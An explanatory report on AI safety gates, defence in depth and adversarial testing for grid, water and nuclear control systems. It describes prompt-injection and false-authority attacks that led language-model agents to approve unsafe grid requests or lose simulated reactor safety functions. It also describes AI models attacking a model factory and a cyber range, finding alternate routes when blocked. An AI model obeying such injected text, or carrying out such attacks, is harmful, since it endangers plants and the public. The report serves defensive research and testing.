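A safety gate protects a plant only if it blocks the AI's wrong commands. When both rely on the same false reading, the AI may propose a dangerous command and the gate may let it through. Defence in depth therefore depends on how independent the layers are, which engineers can test by measuring how often they fail together.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

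If two layers each miss one dangerous command in 100 (*p* = 0.01) and their misses are independent, both miss only one in 10,000 (*p* × *p*).

Engineers call the fraction of each layer's misses that have a shared cause beta (*β*). If it is a tenth, both layers can miss the same command in two ways:

- The shared cause defeats both, with a chance of *β* × *p* = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Each layer misses for its own reasons, with a chance of ((1 − *β*) × *p*)² = 0.009² = 0.000081.

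The total is 0.001081, or about one in 925. More than 90% of it comes from the shared cause, and this affects which improvements are worth making.

| Arrangement | Chance that every layer misses |
|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two layers, a tenth of misses shared | 1 in 925 |
| The same, plus a third layer with the same shared cause | 1 in 999 |
| Two layers that each miss half as often, a tenth of misses shared | 1 in 1,922 |
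| Two layers, a hundredth of misses shared | 1 in 5,050 |

The third layer achieves almost nothing, while cutting the shared fraction to a hundredth makes joint misses more than five times rarer.

Engineers seldom know in advance what fraction of misses two layers share. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than independence predicts. To measure the shared fraction, a tester can collect dangerous commands that the first layer missed and count how many the second also misses. The second layer would miss about 1 in 100 of these commands if the layers were independent, and about 11 in 100 if they shared a tenth of their misses. A few hundred trials would reveal that difference, whereas directly measuring how often both layers miss a dangerous command would take tens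 of thousands.

This arithmetic applies to accidental failures, but an attacker looks for the shared cause and triggers it on purpose. A sensor that rarely breaks can therefore still make both layers fail. Attackers can also target the last layer directly, as the Triton intruders did.

### Simplex: a trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture lets a plant use a controller that nobody can verify. This complex controller normally runs the plant, a simple controller that engineers have proved safe is the backup, and a decision module switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

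The difficulty is switching to the simple controller early enough to prevent an accident. Designers therefore use the idea of a recoverable state, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as one from which the simple controller can keep the plant safe from then on. Before each step, the decision module computes the state that the complex controller's command would produce. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through; otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

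A plant that starts in a recoverable state stays safe because every command that goes through leaves the simple controller able to recover it. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switching rule. The complex controller can be a neural network or even a human pilot, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Simplex also automates the return to conventional control that operators should prepare for under the joint guidance of December 2025.

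*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested the design in a detailed simulation of a small local grid. A neural network regulated the voltage of a solar installation, with a conventional controller in reserve. The researchers used a barrier function to prove the conventional controller safe and to derive the rule for switching between the two controllers. Across three grid layouts, the network brought the voltage to its target 29 to 34 percent sooner than the conventional controller.

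To test the decision module, the researchers replaced the neural network with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. The module took over after 127.4 time steps on average, and the voltage would have exceeded its limit after 130.2. Each step lasted 3.2 milliseconds, so the module acted about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. This is a good result, since switching much earlier would make less use of the neural network, which is the better controller in normal operation. The grid also stayed safe when the researchers attacked the neural network with misleading inputs.

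Simplex can also suffer common-cause failures. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if all three parts run on one computer, an operating-system fault can crash the simple controller or the decision module. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts these two parts on a separate chip, where malware in the complex controller can't easily reach them. A separate chip doesn't help if the decision module reads a false voltage. Xia notes that Simplex designs assume the decision module receives the true state of the plant.

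### Shields for learned controllers

A shield blocks a learned controller's individual unsafe actions and otherwise leaves it free to act. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and users draw 0 to 1 litres a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or shut for at least three seconds after each change.

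The shield blocks commands to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with nobody drawing water brings the level to 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, which is just acceptable. From 94, it would reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level is at least 4 litres, because if the valve shut at 3, the tank could empty before the valve was allowed to open again. An alarm at 99 litres would come too late, because the valve might not yet be allowed to shut.

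For more complicated plants, software finds these limits by treating control as a game against the plant. It assumes that inflow and demand always take their worst permitted values, marks every state from which the tank could overflow or run empty whatever the controller does, and blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. Even the game for this small tank had 602 states. The shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can sit after the controller and replace unsafe actions. A utility could add the second kind to a controller it already owns, because the controller needs no changes.

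The shield's guarantee, like the proofs about controllers, depends on the model of the plant. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in plants that fit the model, so they count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield. The shield also has to stay on after training, because the controller may never learn to avoid the actions the shield corrects.

### TwinGridShield: a gate for language-model agents

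*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents that operate a transmission grid. The agent can propose only four types of command: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers' load, or do nothing. The gate first checks that the command is well formed, for example that the line exists and the number is in range. It then uses a simplified power-flow model to calculate what the command would do to a copy of the current grid state. The predicted grid must remain connected, and line flows, generator output and disconnected load must stay within their limits.

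If *x* is the grid's state and *a* is the command, the gate releases *a* only when

*a* is well formed and *f*(*x*, *a*) is in *S*,

where *f* predicts the next state and *S* is the set of states that respect every limit. Otherwise the gate changes nothing, lists the limits that the command would break and refers the case to a human operator. The gate ignores the text that led to the command, so it treats a prompt injection and an honest mistake alike.

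Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside *S*, on three assumptions:

- Every command to the equipment passes through the gate.
- The equipment carries out only commands that the gate has released.
- The model exactly predicts every quantity that the limits cover.

The proof is a few lines long because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. A utility can make the two assumptions about bypassing the gate fairly credible with access controls and an isolating kernel such as seL4. It can't make the assumption of exact prediction credible, because no model of a working grid is exact.

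Rafy tested the gate on a standard model grid with 14 buses and 20 lines. A random program, not a language model, proposed the commands. For 500 simulated attacks, Rafy set the program to choose an unsafe command 84 percent of the time, and it produced 421 unsafe commands. The gate released none of them, while a check of the commands' form released all 421 and a text filter released 210. The filter looked for four suspicious markers, which appeared in only two of the four styles of injected text.

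These results are weaker than they look. Rafy used the same model and limits to decide which commands were unsafe and to run the gate, so the zero shows only that the software follows its rule, as Rafy acknowledges. The filter's result depends on how many of the simulated attacks carried a visible marker, so it can't be read as a success rate against real injections.

In a second, much more informative experiment, Rafy left the gate's model unchanged but altered the simulated grid, then counted how many unsafe commands the gate released.

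| Size of the error | Load readings wrong by up to this much | True line ratings below the model by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% of unsafe commands released | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

A 5 percent error in the line ratings did more harm than a 20 percent error in the load readings. The load errors were random at each bus and partly cancelled out, whereas the ratings were all too high. Fixed ratings could all be too high on a hot, still day, when every line in a region cools poorly. Lowering the ratings in the gate's model would protect against this, but the gate would then block some safe commands.

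The experiment covers one command at a time, on a small grid with line ratings that Rafy assigned. It ignores voltage limits and doesn't test whether several individually acceptable commands could be dangerous together.

### Xia's test of shared evidence

Xia tested what happens when the gate has false information about the grid. The test used a simulated distribution feeder (the local network that delivers power to customers) with 123 buses and 26 solar installations. Operators had limited how much power the installations could export, and each request was to relax some of those limits. Too much export pushes the voltage above its legal maximum, set here at 1.05 times the nominal value.

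A conventional gate estimates the present voltage, adds the rise its model predicts, and compares the total with the limit. In a hypothetical example, the true voltage is 1.040 and the request would raise it by 0.015, to an unsafe 1.055. If an attacker falsifies the solar installations' reports so that the gate estimates the present voltage as 1.030, the gate calculates a total of 1.045 and approves the request.

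Utilities run bad-data tests to catch false readings. These tests check each measurement against the value that the others imply. A distribution feeder has few meters, so few measurements are available to expose a false report from a solar installation. In Xia's feeder, typically only 1 percent of a change in an installation's reported power showed up as a disagreement, because the state estimate shifted to match the rest.

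Xia's alternative gate uses customers' smart meters, which report through a channel the attacker doesn't control. It reads four meters where the request should raise the voltage most and adds the predicted rise to each reading. In the example, a meter that reads 1.041 gives a total of 1.056, so the gate blocks the request. If a request passes, the gate applies a quarter or half of it and checks that the voltage responds as the model predicted.

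Xia ran 1,654 requests, all close to the limit. Unlike Rafy, Xia scored them against a separate simulation of the true grid, which the gates had no access to.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under false data | Safe requests rejected with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
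| Conventional, asking the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters and a partial trial | 3.1% | 22% |

The conventional gate would have rejected 99 percent of the same unsafe requests without the attack, but it missed 95 percent when it relied on the same false data as the requester. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a layer's failure rate in normal conditions is a poor guide to its failure rate under attack. A gate without bad-data tests, which Xia built to resemble TwinGridShield, approved every unsafe request.

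The independent gate has a substantial drawback, but it affects a narrower range of requests than the 22 percent figure suggests. Every safe request in the study was within 1 percent of the voltage limit, and the gate mostly rejected those nearest the limit. Xia proposes using the gate only for requests with a small predicted margin. On-demand meter readings take minutes, which is fast enough for raising a solar export limit but far too slow for the voltage control that Damare and colleagues studied.

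The conventional gate's 95 percent and the independent gate's 3.1 percent are based on 147 unsafe requests in the false-data trials, not on all 1,654. Allowing for chance, the independent gate's true figure in this simulation could be between about 1 and 7 percent, still far below the conventional gate's.

Some faults affected the independent meters too. When the utility's records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the feeder's three phases, the conventional gate approved 42 percent of unsafe requests and the independent gate 12 percent. The same records also list which phase each smart meter measures, so one clerical error could cause errors in both the model and the meter data used to check it.

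### Attacks adapted to each gate

The false data in the main experiment targeted the conventional gate. A real attacker who knew about the new gate would adapt, so Xia designed attacks against each gate and tested them on 300 fresh requests, 143 of them unsafe.

In the first round, the independent gate approved 87 percent of unsafe requests. It took the present voltage from independent meters, but calculated the expected voltage rise partly from the output that the solar installations reported. False reports could therefore make a large increase look small. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the export limits that the operator had set, which the attacker couldn't alter.

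After the repair, attacks designed for the independent gate got 20 percent of unsafe requests through. An attack designed for the conventional gate had got 11 percent of the same requests through, so adapting the attack nearly doubled its success rate.

Xia also tested a more obvious use of the smart meters, feeding their readings into the state estimate with all the other data. An adapted attack got 78 percent of unsafe requests past that gate. The state estimate is a compromise between all its measurements, so four genuine readings corrected it only slightly. In the earlier trials they had typically removed 16 percent of the attacker's shift. Setting the estimate in advance to treat the solar reports as less reliable cut the share of unsafe requests that got through to 36 percent. Independent evidence was most useful when it could override the other data instead of being averaged with them.

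Most requests that got past the repaired gate would have exceeded the voltage limit only slightly. Among the 39 requests that would have exceeded it by more than half a percent, the adapted attacks got 1.7 percent past the independent gate and 43 percent past the gate that mixed the meter readings into the estimate.

### Trials with language-model agents

Xia then replaced the simple request program with three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each agent could run the state estimate, predict a request's effect, read smart meters and try part of a request before deciding. Xia expected agents without a gate to fail in the same way as the conventional gate, because they received the same false estimate.

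The agents chose to read the independent meters in 89 to 100 percent of cases, noticed that the readings were above the estimate, and reduced, rejected or escalated the requests. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under false data caused a violation, while a simple program that trusted the estimate approved all 174 requests.

The agents' caution was less reliable than the independent gate. Xia added a prompt injection, a note supposedly from the company managing the solar installations, saying that verification wasn't required. The note led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them where the model predicted the largest rise. Opus approved no unsafe requests. When Xia applied the gate to the agents' decisions, it blocked every violation the note had caused.

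In safe cases without an attack, the agents also released only 68 to 76 percent of the requested solar export, compared with 96 percent for the simple program behind the independent gate. A trusting program with a gate may therefore serve an operator better than a cautious agent without one.

In a final trial, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent gate as a tool, first optional and then compulsory. When it was optional, Haiku used it in 93 percent of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, which rose from 10 to 12 for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet, out of 164 unsafe requests each. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all the violations came from requests that the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because of incorrect phase records.

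Compulsory checks are still useful. For a program that never checked anything, the requirement prevented all 72 violations, although it also blocked every safe request because the program never asked for approval. The requirement matters most when an agent would otherwise skip the check, and a utility can't know in advance which model, or which sentence in a maintenance ticket, will lead to that. Once an agent checks reliably, improving safety further requires a better gate.

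### What one researcher's simulation can support

Rafy and Xia each worked alone, and each chose the grid, the attacks, the gate and the scoring method. Neither study involved physical equipment. Even so, one realistic simulation in which a physics-based gate approves 95 percent of dangerous commands is enough to refute the general claim that such a gate will stop any dangerous command an AI proposes.

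They also give reasonable support for the explanation. Xia gave every gate the same requests and meter readings, so the large gap between the gates probably comes from how they used the evidence. Xia also reports failed predictions, which makes the study more credible. Besides the wrong guess about the agents, Xia predicted that at least 90 percent of the adapted attacks would shift the calculated voltage rise by no more than 0.2 percent, but only 71 percent stayed within that limit.

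The percentages shouldn't be applied to a working utility. Xia made the test harder than ordinary operation by placing every request near the limit and giving the attacker full knowledge of the operator's model. Other choices may have made it easier, since Xia searched only a fixed set of attacks on one feeder and all three language models came from one company. Attacks on the same gate by a team that didn't design it would add more than many more runs by its inventor.

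### Human approval as a layer

The gates in both studies pass blocked commands to a human operator, and many utilities would also want a person to approve commands that an AI proposes. Approval involves both a technical barrier that stops the AI from acting alone and a person's judgement about whether the action is wise. Engineers have tested the barrier much more thoroughly than the judgement.

Mylonas and colleagues built an approval check into their agent for a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. When the model proposes an action that needs approval, protective software suspends it and issues a single-use token tied to that user, that action and its exact settings. By default the token expires after 300 seconds. Across four language models and 1,416 test runs, no such action went ahead without approval. When the researchers removed the protective software and kept the same model,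 all 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without it. The actions were simulations and forecasts, not switching commands, but the results are good evidence that the software, not the model, prevented unapproved actions.

In those tests, a program rather than a person played the operator and approved what the agent proposed. In three of 60 ordinary approval runs in the main experiment, the agent asked to simulate the loss of one line when the task specified two. The software correctly held these proposals for approval, but only an attentive operator would have noticed the missing line. The agent also sometimes retrieved real figures from the wrong source, such as a solar forecast when the question was about wind. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room experiment that will test, among other things, whether operators notice such errors.

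The main doubt about human approval is over-reliance, or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them properly. Rafy warns that repeated suggestions from an agent can create it. If an operator approves 40 proposals a day and one in 200 is dangerous, she sees about one dangerous proposal every five days. The other 199 are safe, and with each one she learns to see checking as a waste of time.

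None of these experiments measured this tendency. The clearest evidence from a working utility is the 2003 blackout, when FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean the grid was healthy. They were relying on a display, not an AI, but the software fault that disabled the alarms also made their oversight ineffective. An operator who approves an AI's command while looking at the same false state estimate has the same weakness as Xia's conventional gate.

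Too many warnings can be as harmful as none. If one near-limit request in 100 were unsafe, a gate with Xia's 22 percent rejection rate would send about 228 of every 1,000 requests to the operator, and at most 10 of those would be dangerous. An operator who finds 19 out of 20 warnings false will be tempted to override the next one. Short deadlines, like those in Belgian grid control rooms, strengthen that temptation.

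Utilities can make approval more independent by showing the operator something the AI didn't choose, such as a reading from a separate meter next to the estimate, or the limit that a blocked command would break. To measure how well this works, a supervisor can mix known dangerous proposals with ordinary ones on a training simulator and count how many of the dangerous ones the operator approves, once with correct data on the screen and once with the same false data that misled the AI. The second count measures how often the operator fails when the other layer has already failed.

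## Adversarial tests in simulators and laboratories

Xia's safety gate did much worse against attacks designed specifically for it, and other parts of an AI system may have the same weakness. Researchers have looked for this weakness by attacking learned grid controllers, intrusion-detection software for a water plant, and language models that run a simulated nuclear plant. Others have tested AI as the attacker, against a model factory and a company network. Good results in one kind of test don't carry over to the other, because an AI operator that ignores every forged message can't protect a PLC from an intruder on the network, and a well-defended network can still contain an AI operator that acts on a forged e-mail.

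### Learned grid controllers

"Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) is a series of contests in which software has to keep a simulated transmission grid running. The leading entries use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Every five simulated minutes, the program receives the state of the grid and may switch lines within substations or change generator output, and the run ends if there is a blackout.

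Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a program to attack two power-grid controllers that had won contests in 2020 (*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*). The attacker could disconnect power lines at most once every 50 steps, or about four hours. It could target only about a sixth of the lines, and the researchers excluded any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout. They ran 10 test scenarios of up to three days each, then repeated them with an attacker that disconnected lines at random.

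| Controller and grid | Average time to blackout, no attack | Random attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14 buses | 68 hours | 29 hours | 13 hours |
| KAIST, 36 substations | 62 hours | 4.6 hours | 2.9 hours |
| PARL, 36 substations | No blackout in 72 hours | 8.7 hours | 35 minutes |

The PARL controller had a perfect record in normal operation but the worst result under attack. In most runs, a single attack by the trained attacker caused a blackout. The attacker also didn't need the controller's code. An attacker trained on the KAIST controller cut the running time of a different contest entry from 38 hours to about 8, so a utility would gain little by keeping its software secret.

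Pan and colleagues did not test a human operator or a conventional program against the same attacks, and losing certain lines might cause a blackout under any operator. But at least some of the blackouts were avoidable. After further training against these attacks, the KAIST controller lasted 28 hours under attack, compared with about 4 before.

A second 2021 study, *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, reports that attacks on learned controllers overloaded power lines for more than 8 hours of a 24-hour test. Both studies are old, and newer controllers may do better, but the studies still show that a controller's score in a contest without an attacker is a poor guide to how it will perform under attack.

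### Attack detectors on a Singapore water testbed

Some AI systems only monitor a plant and raise an alarm when its readings look abnormal. A flaw in such a detector is still serious, because an attacker who fools it may keep operators from noticing that the process has changed.

Much of the research on these detectors uses the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant with six treatment stages at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), its operators created a public dataset by running it continuously for eleven days, seven without attacks and four in which they carried out 36 attacks. Some attacks were meant to overflow or empty tanks, and others to break pipes or stop filtration.

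*SRLR* (2025) reports 449,919 test samples from 51 sensors and actuators, about 12 percent of them taken during attacks. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore be right about 88 percent of the time. Samples from the same attack are also closely related, so the number of attacks, 36, is a better measure of the dataset's size than the number of samples.

*Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) found that small, calculated changes to the readings significantly reduced the accuracy of a learned detector on the SWaT testbed. But SWaT also has rule checkers, simple programs that test whether sensor readings and the positions of pumps and valves are physically consistent. These caught 88.12 percent of the attacks. When the researchers reworked the attacks to deceive the rule checkers as well, the learned detector's accuracy rose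 to 86.11 percent. This is good evidence for combining layers that work in different ways, because changing the attacks to deceive one layer made them easier for the other to detect.

An attacker who knows the plant can still get around some physical checks. In *ConAML* (2020), the attacker controls several flow meters whose readings must always rank in the same order because of how the pipes connect. The researchers confirmed this order with the testbed's managers, then constructed false readings that preserved it and evaded a machine-learning detector.

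An attacker might also slowly change what a detector treats as normal if the detector keeps learning after installation. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested this data poisoning with SWaT attacks such as falsely reporting a low water level so that a tank overflows. The researchers had to leave out five other sensor attacks because the readings involved had different statistics in the training and test periods and the detector modelled them very poorly. A city's treatment works, which runs through every season, would probably have far more of these shifts in its readings.

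These detector results measure missed alarms, not how often a tank overflows. A missed alarm causes harm only if the attack works and no other layer stops it.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures physical consequences more directly, although its nuclear plant is simulated only as text and numbers. Five language-model agents run the plant. One is in command, two operate the reactor and turbine sides, one does minor work in the field, and one reviews the others' decisions. A run ends as soon as the plant loses any one of its six critical safety functions. The simulator determines this from the state of the plant, so nobody has to judge whether an agent's reply sounds dangerous.

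The attacker is another language model that can only send messages, up to ten per session. It can pose as a regulator, a manager or a supplier with a new procedure, or send messages through a compromised program that the operators consult. After each message, it receives a short summary of what happened. High-impact actions need approval from a simulated human, which is a fixed set of rules.

The researchers recorded 149 attack sessions and replayed the same messages to teams built on four different models. They also tested two of the models with newly generated attacks, running 574 trials on each.

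| Model used for all five operators | Replayed sessions that lost a safety function | Trials with new attacks that did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 of 149 (11.4%) | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 149 (8.7%) | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 of 149 (12.1%) | Not run |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 of 149 (11.4%) | Not run |

Haiku had the best result on the replayed sessions but did much worse than GPT-5.4-mini against new attacks. Part of the change in ranking may come from how the researchers selected the 149 sessions. Even so, a utility that compared the two models with a fixed list of old attacks could have bought the one that does worse against new attacks.

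Falsely claiming authority was the most effective strategy. It succeeded in 37.8 percent of new trials against GPT-5.4-mini and 54.2 percent against Haiku. Attempts to extract the agents' hidden instructions led to the loss of a safety function in only about a tenth of trials.

Adding defences helped GPT-5.4-mini but not Haiku. With all ten optional safeguards switched on, GPT-5.4-mini's loss rate fell from 27.1 to 20.2 percent, while Haiku's went from 36.4 to 38.5 percent, a change too small to mean much. In one arrangement, adding the reviewing agent cut GPT-5.4-mini's losses from 20.8 to 1.4 percent, while Haiku's rose from 33.3 to 43.1 percent. With 72 sessions in each arrangement, Haiku's rise could be chance, but GPT-5.4-mini's fall almost certainly isn't. In the logs, the Haiku reviewer approved many requests based on false authority that the GPT-5.4-mini reviewer had vetoed, which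 partly explains the difference. A reviewer built on the same model as the operators is likely to share their mistakes, so using one model for both roles is another possible source of common-cause failure.

Using different models might reduce that problem. Fifty sessions defeated at least one of the four teams but none defeated all four, and Lee and colleagues suggest that a panel of different models, each with a veto, would have blocked all 50. They call the failures nearly disjoint, but the result is close to what independent failures would produce. If the four models had failed independently at the rates in the table, about 55 sessions would have defeated at least one and practically none would have defeated all four. The result is still encouraging, but nobody wrote messages designed to persuade the whole panel, and the vetoes would also block some actions that the plant needs.

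All four models are fairly small, and stronger ones may resist better. The joint guidance of December 2025 also already advises against giving language models a part in safety decisions, as this setting does. The percentages are weak evidence about real reactors, but the tests show that ordinary-looking messages, sent without access to the control network, can lead a team of AI operators to disable the protection of a simulated plant.

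### Booz Allen's model factory

In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen published a test in which AI attacked a model factory at the company's laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The factory had PLCs from several manufacturers, operator screens, a SCADA platform, a motor and a robotic arm, all on a network divided into office, intermediate and production zones. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the company used two advanced AI models, which it did not name. The operators told the models which parts of the network they could attack and gave them general directions, but no source code or engineering documents.

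The models achieved all eight objectives the company had set. In one run, they went from a breached perimeter to actions inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, and in another they found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes. The test shows that the models could find and prepare the attacks, but they had to stop for human approval before exploiting any flaw or taking any action with a physical effect.

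According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, in one attack a model altered the wrong version of an operator display, detected that nothing had changed, then found the right version and took over the control-room screens. It also found a SCADA gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could send commands to the machines and falsify what operators saw. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model identified this possibility but did not deceive operators covertly. An operator would notice a full-screen takeover at once, but might not notice a false but believable tank level for hours.

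Some defences worked, at least for a while. Firewalls, network separation and protective software on computers slowed the models or flagged their activity. A PLC rejected a stop command at first, and in one run a local-control setting prevented the model from starting a motor remotely. Such a setting is cheap and resembles the switch that federal agencies had told operators to put in the "run" position before the attacks of July 2026. However, the models often found another method or route when blocked.

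Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises security services for industrial systems, and ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes a new product for misdirecting AI attackers, which the company says cut their success by more than 95 percent in its own testing. The company also chose the objectives and the equipment, and nobody has repeated the test independently. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) and the other reports give the eight successes but not the number of attempts. The general finding is still credible, because the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal protocols, which skilled intruders had long used without AI, though more slowly.

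### Plans, exploits and a company network

Frenos, another company that sells cybersecurity, tested a narrower skill. Its researchers gave ten unnamed models a description of an industrial target, some initial access, a list of possible actions and a goal, and asked for a complete plan of attack. They then simulated each plan to check whether it would have reached its goal. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests, of which 2,520 asked for complete plans and most of the others tested single decisions.

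Performance varied widely. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that the three best commercial models succeeded in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts and three others in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Among the four models whose weights anyone can download, the best non-American one reached 36.2 percent and the best American one 5.2 percent. The models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. But one of the company's founders told Sabin (*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, 2026) that the researchers had used simple supporting software and that better tools could have raised the scores.

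The lower scores are less reassuring than they seem. If a model succeeds in 18 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has an 86 percent chance of producing at least one working plan in ten attempts. In practice, a model may instead succeed every time on easy targets and never on hard ones. Frenos therefore also measured the share of targets for which a model found a working plan at least once. Defenders can learn more from this share than from the average about the threat from an attacker who keeps trying.

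A plan is also far from a working attack on real equipment. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack on one WAGO PLC to another model from the same manufacturer. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that this took hours and ended by permanently disabling the device. That would be a failure for a spy, but it would still leave a pumping station without its controller, so clumsy attackers are not necessarily safer for a utility than skilled ones.

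Attackers usually have to get through the office network first, as the intruders at the Monterrey water utility tried to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a hardened network of this kind called Zero Energy. It imitates the computers of a fictional research company, not a power plant. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

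AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Many small utilities have no security team that could notice an intruder during those 15 hours, but the result does not show whether the models could then have crossed into a separate control network.

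### What a clean result means

These tests all found failures. Interpreting a test that finds none takes some arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is about 0.049. A system that fails at least 1 percent of the time would therefore have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 attempts. If a system does pass them all, engineers say they have 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is 3 divided by the number of clean attempts.

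This limit is much weaker than it sounds if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A tester who makes 300 independent attempts has only a 3 percent chance of finding the flaw, while an attacker who makes 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of success.

| Attempts in the test, all unsuccessful | Failure rate could still be as high as | Attacker's chance of success in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
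|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10% |

The same arithmetic applies to the tests described above. A detector that caught all 36 attacks in the SWaT dataset could still miss up to 8 percent of similar ones. None of the 149 sessions defeated all four control-room models, but the true rate could still be up to 2 percent.

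Attack attempts are seldom independent in practice. If one sentence always works, the attacker has to find it only once. Similarly, 300 test attempts that are all variations on one idea the system always resists provide little more evidence than a single attempt. A useful test report therefore lists the kinds of attack tried as well as the number of attempts.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on how they reach the system. A public e-mail address or telephone line might allow 10,000 attempts, but a PLC that locks users out after a few wrong passwords and sets off an alarm that someone answers won't. An attacker who can obtain the same AI model can also practise on a private copy, so the utility sees only the one message that works.

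### Attackers who adapt

The 1 percent limit also depends on future attacks resembling those in the test, and a real attacker has good reason to use different ones. Lee and colleagues cite research in which people attacking over several turns of conversation succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defences that had let through fewer than 10 percent of single-message attacks.

Pan and colleagues' work on a grid controller illustrates how training against the wrong attacks can give false confidence. After training against random line failures, the controller lasted about 8.5 hours under random failures, up from 5.4. Against a trained attacker, however, it lasted 2 hours, compared with 4 before the training. Only training against the trained attacker helped the controller withstand it. That training also improved normal operation, where the controller completed all 10 scenarios without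 a blackout.

Even the improved figure of 28 hours is probably optimistic, because the researchers kept the attacker fixed while the controller learned to resist it. They left repeated training of both sides for future work. A fairer test would let the attacker study the improved controller and retrain before attacking, then keep retraining both sides in turn until neither gained much. Repeating these rounds is expensive with human testers but much cheaper with software.

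AI could make such repeated tests practical. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) developed an AI agent that reconstructs known cyberattacks so that defenders can practise against them, and PNNL (2026) says the agent does in minutes what used to take weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes the laboratory using Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Both organisations are describing their own work, and speed alone doesn't show that the imitated attacks are as inventive as a real attacker's. But a utility could at least repeat a test after every software update, when an earlier clean result no longer applies.

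### How closely a testbed resembles a plant

A testbed can be harder to attack than a real plant in some ways and easier in others. AISI's network had no old equipment, cloud services or employees, so it lacked many of the usual weaknesses. But a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network and so skip a stage that the designers had meant them to pass. Specialists made this mistake in a small network built for testing, so a utility should expect its own network to differ from its network diagram.

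That difference is the main reason a clean test result on a copy can mislead. Engineers build a testbed from the equipment they know about, so a copy of a utility's network could pass because it left out an unrecorded cellular modem, like those attackers used in July 2026.

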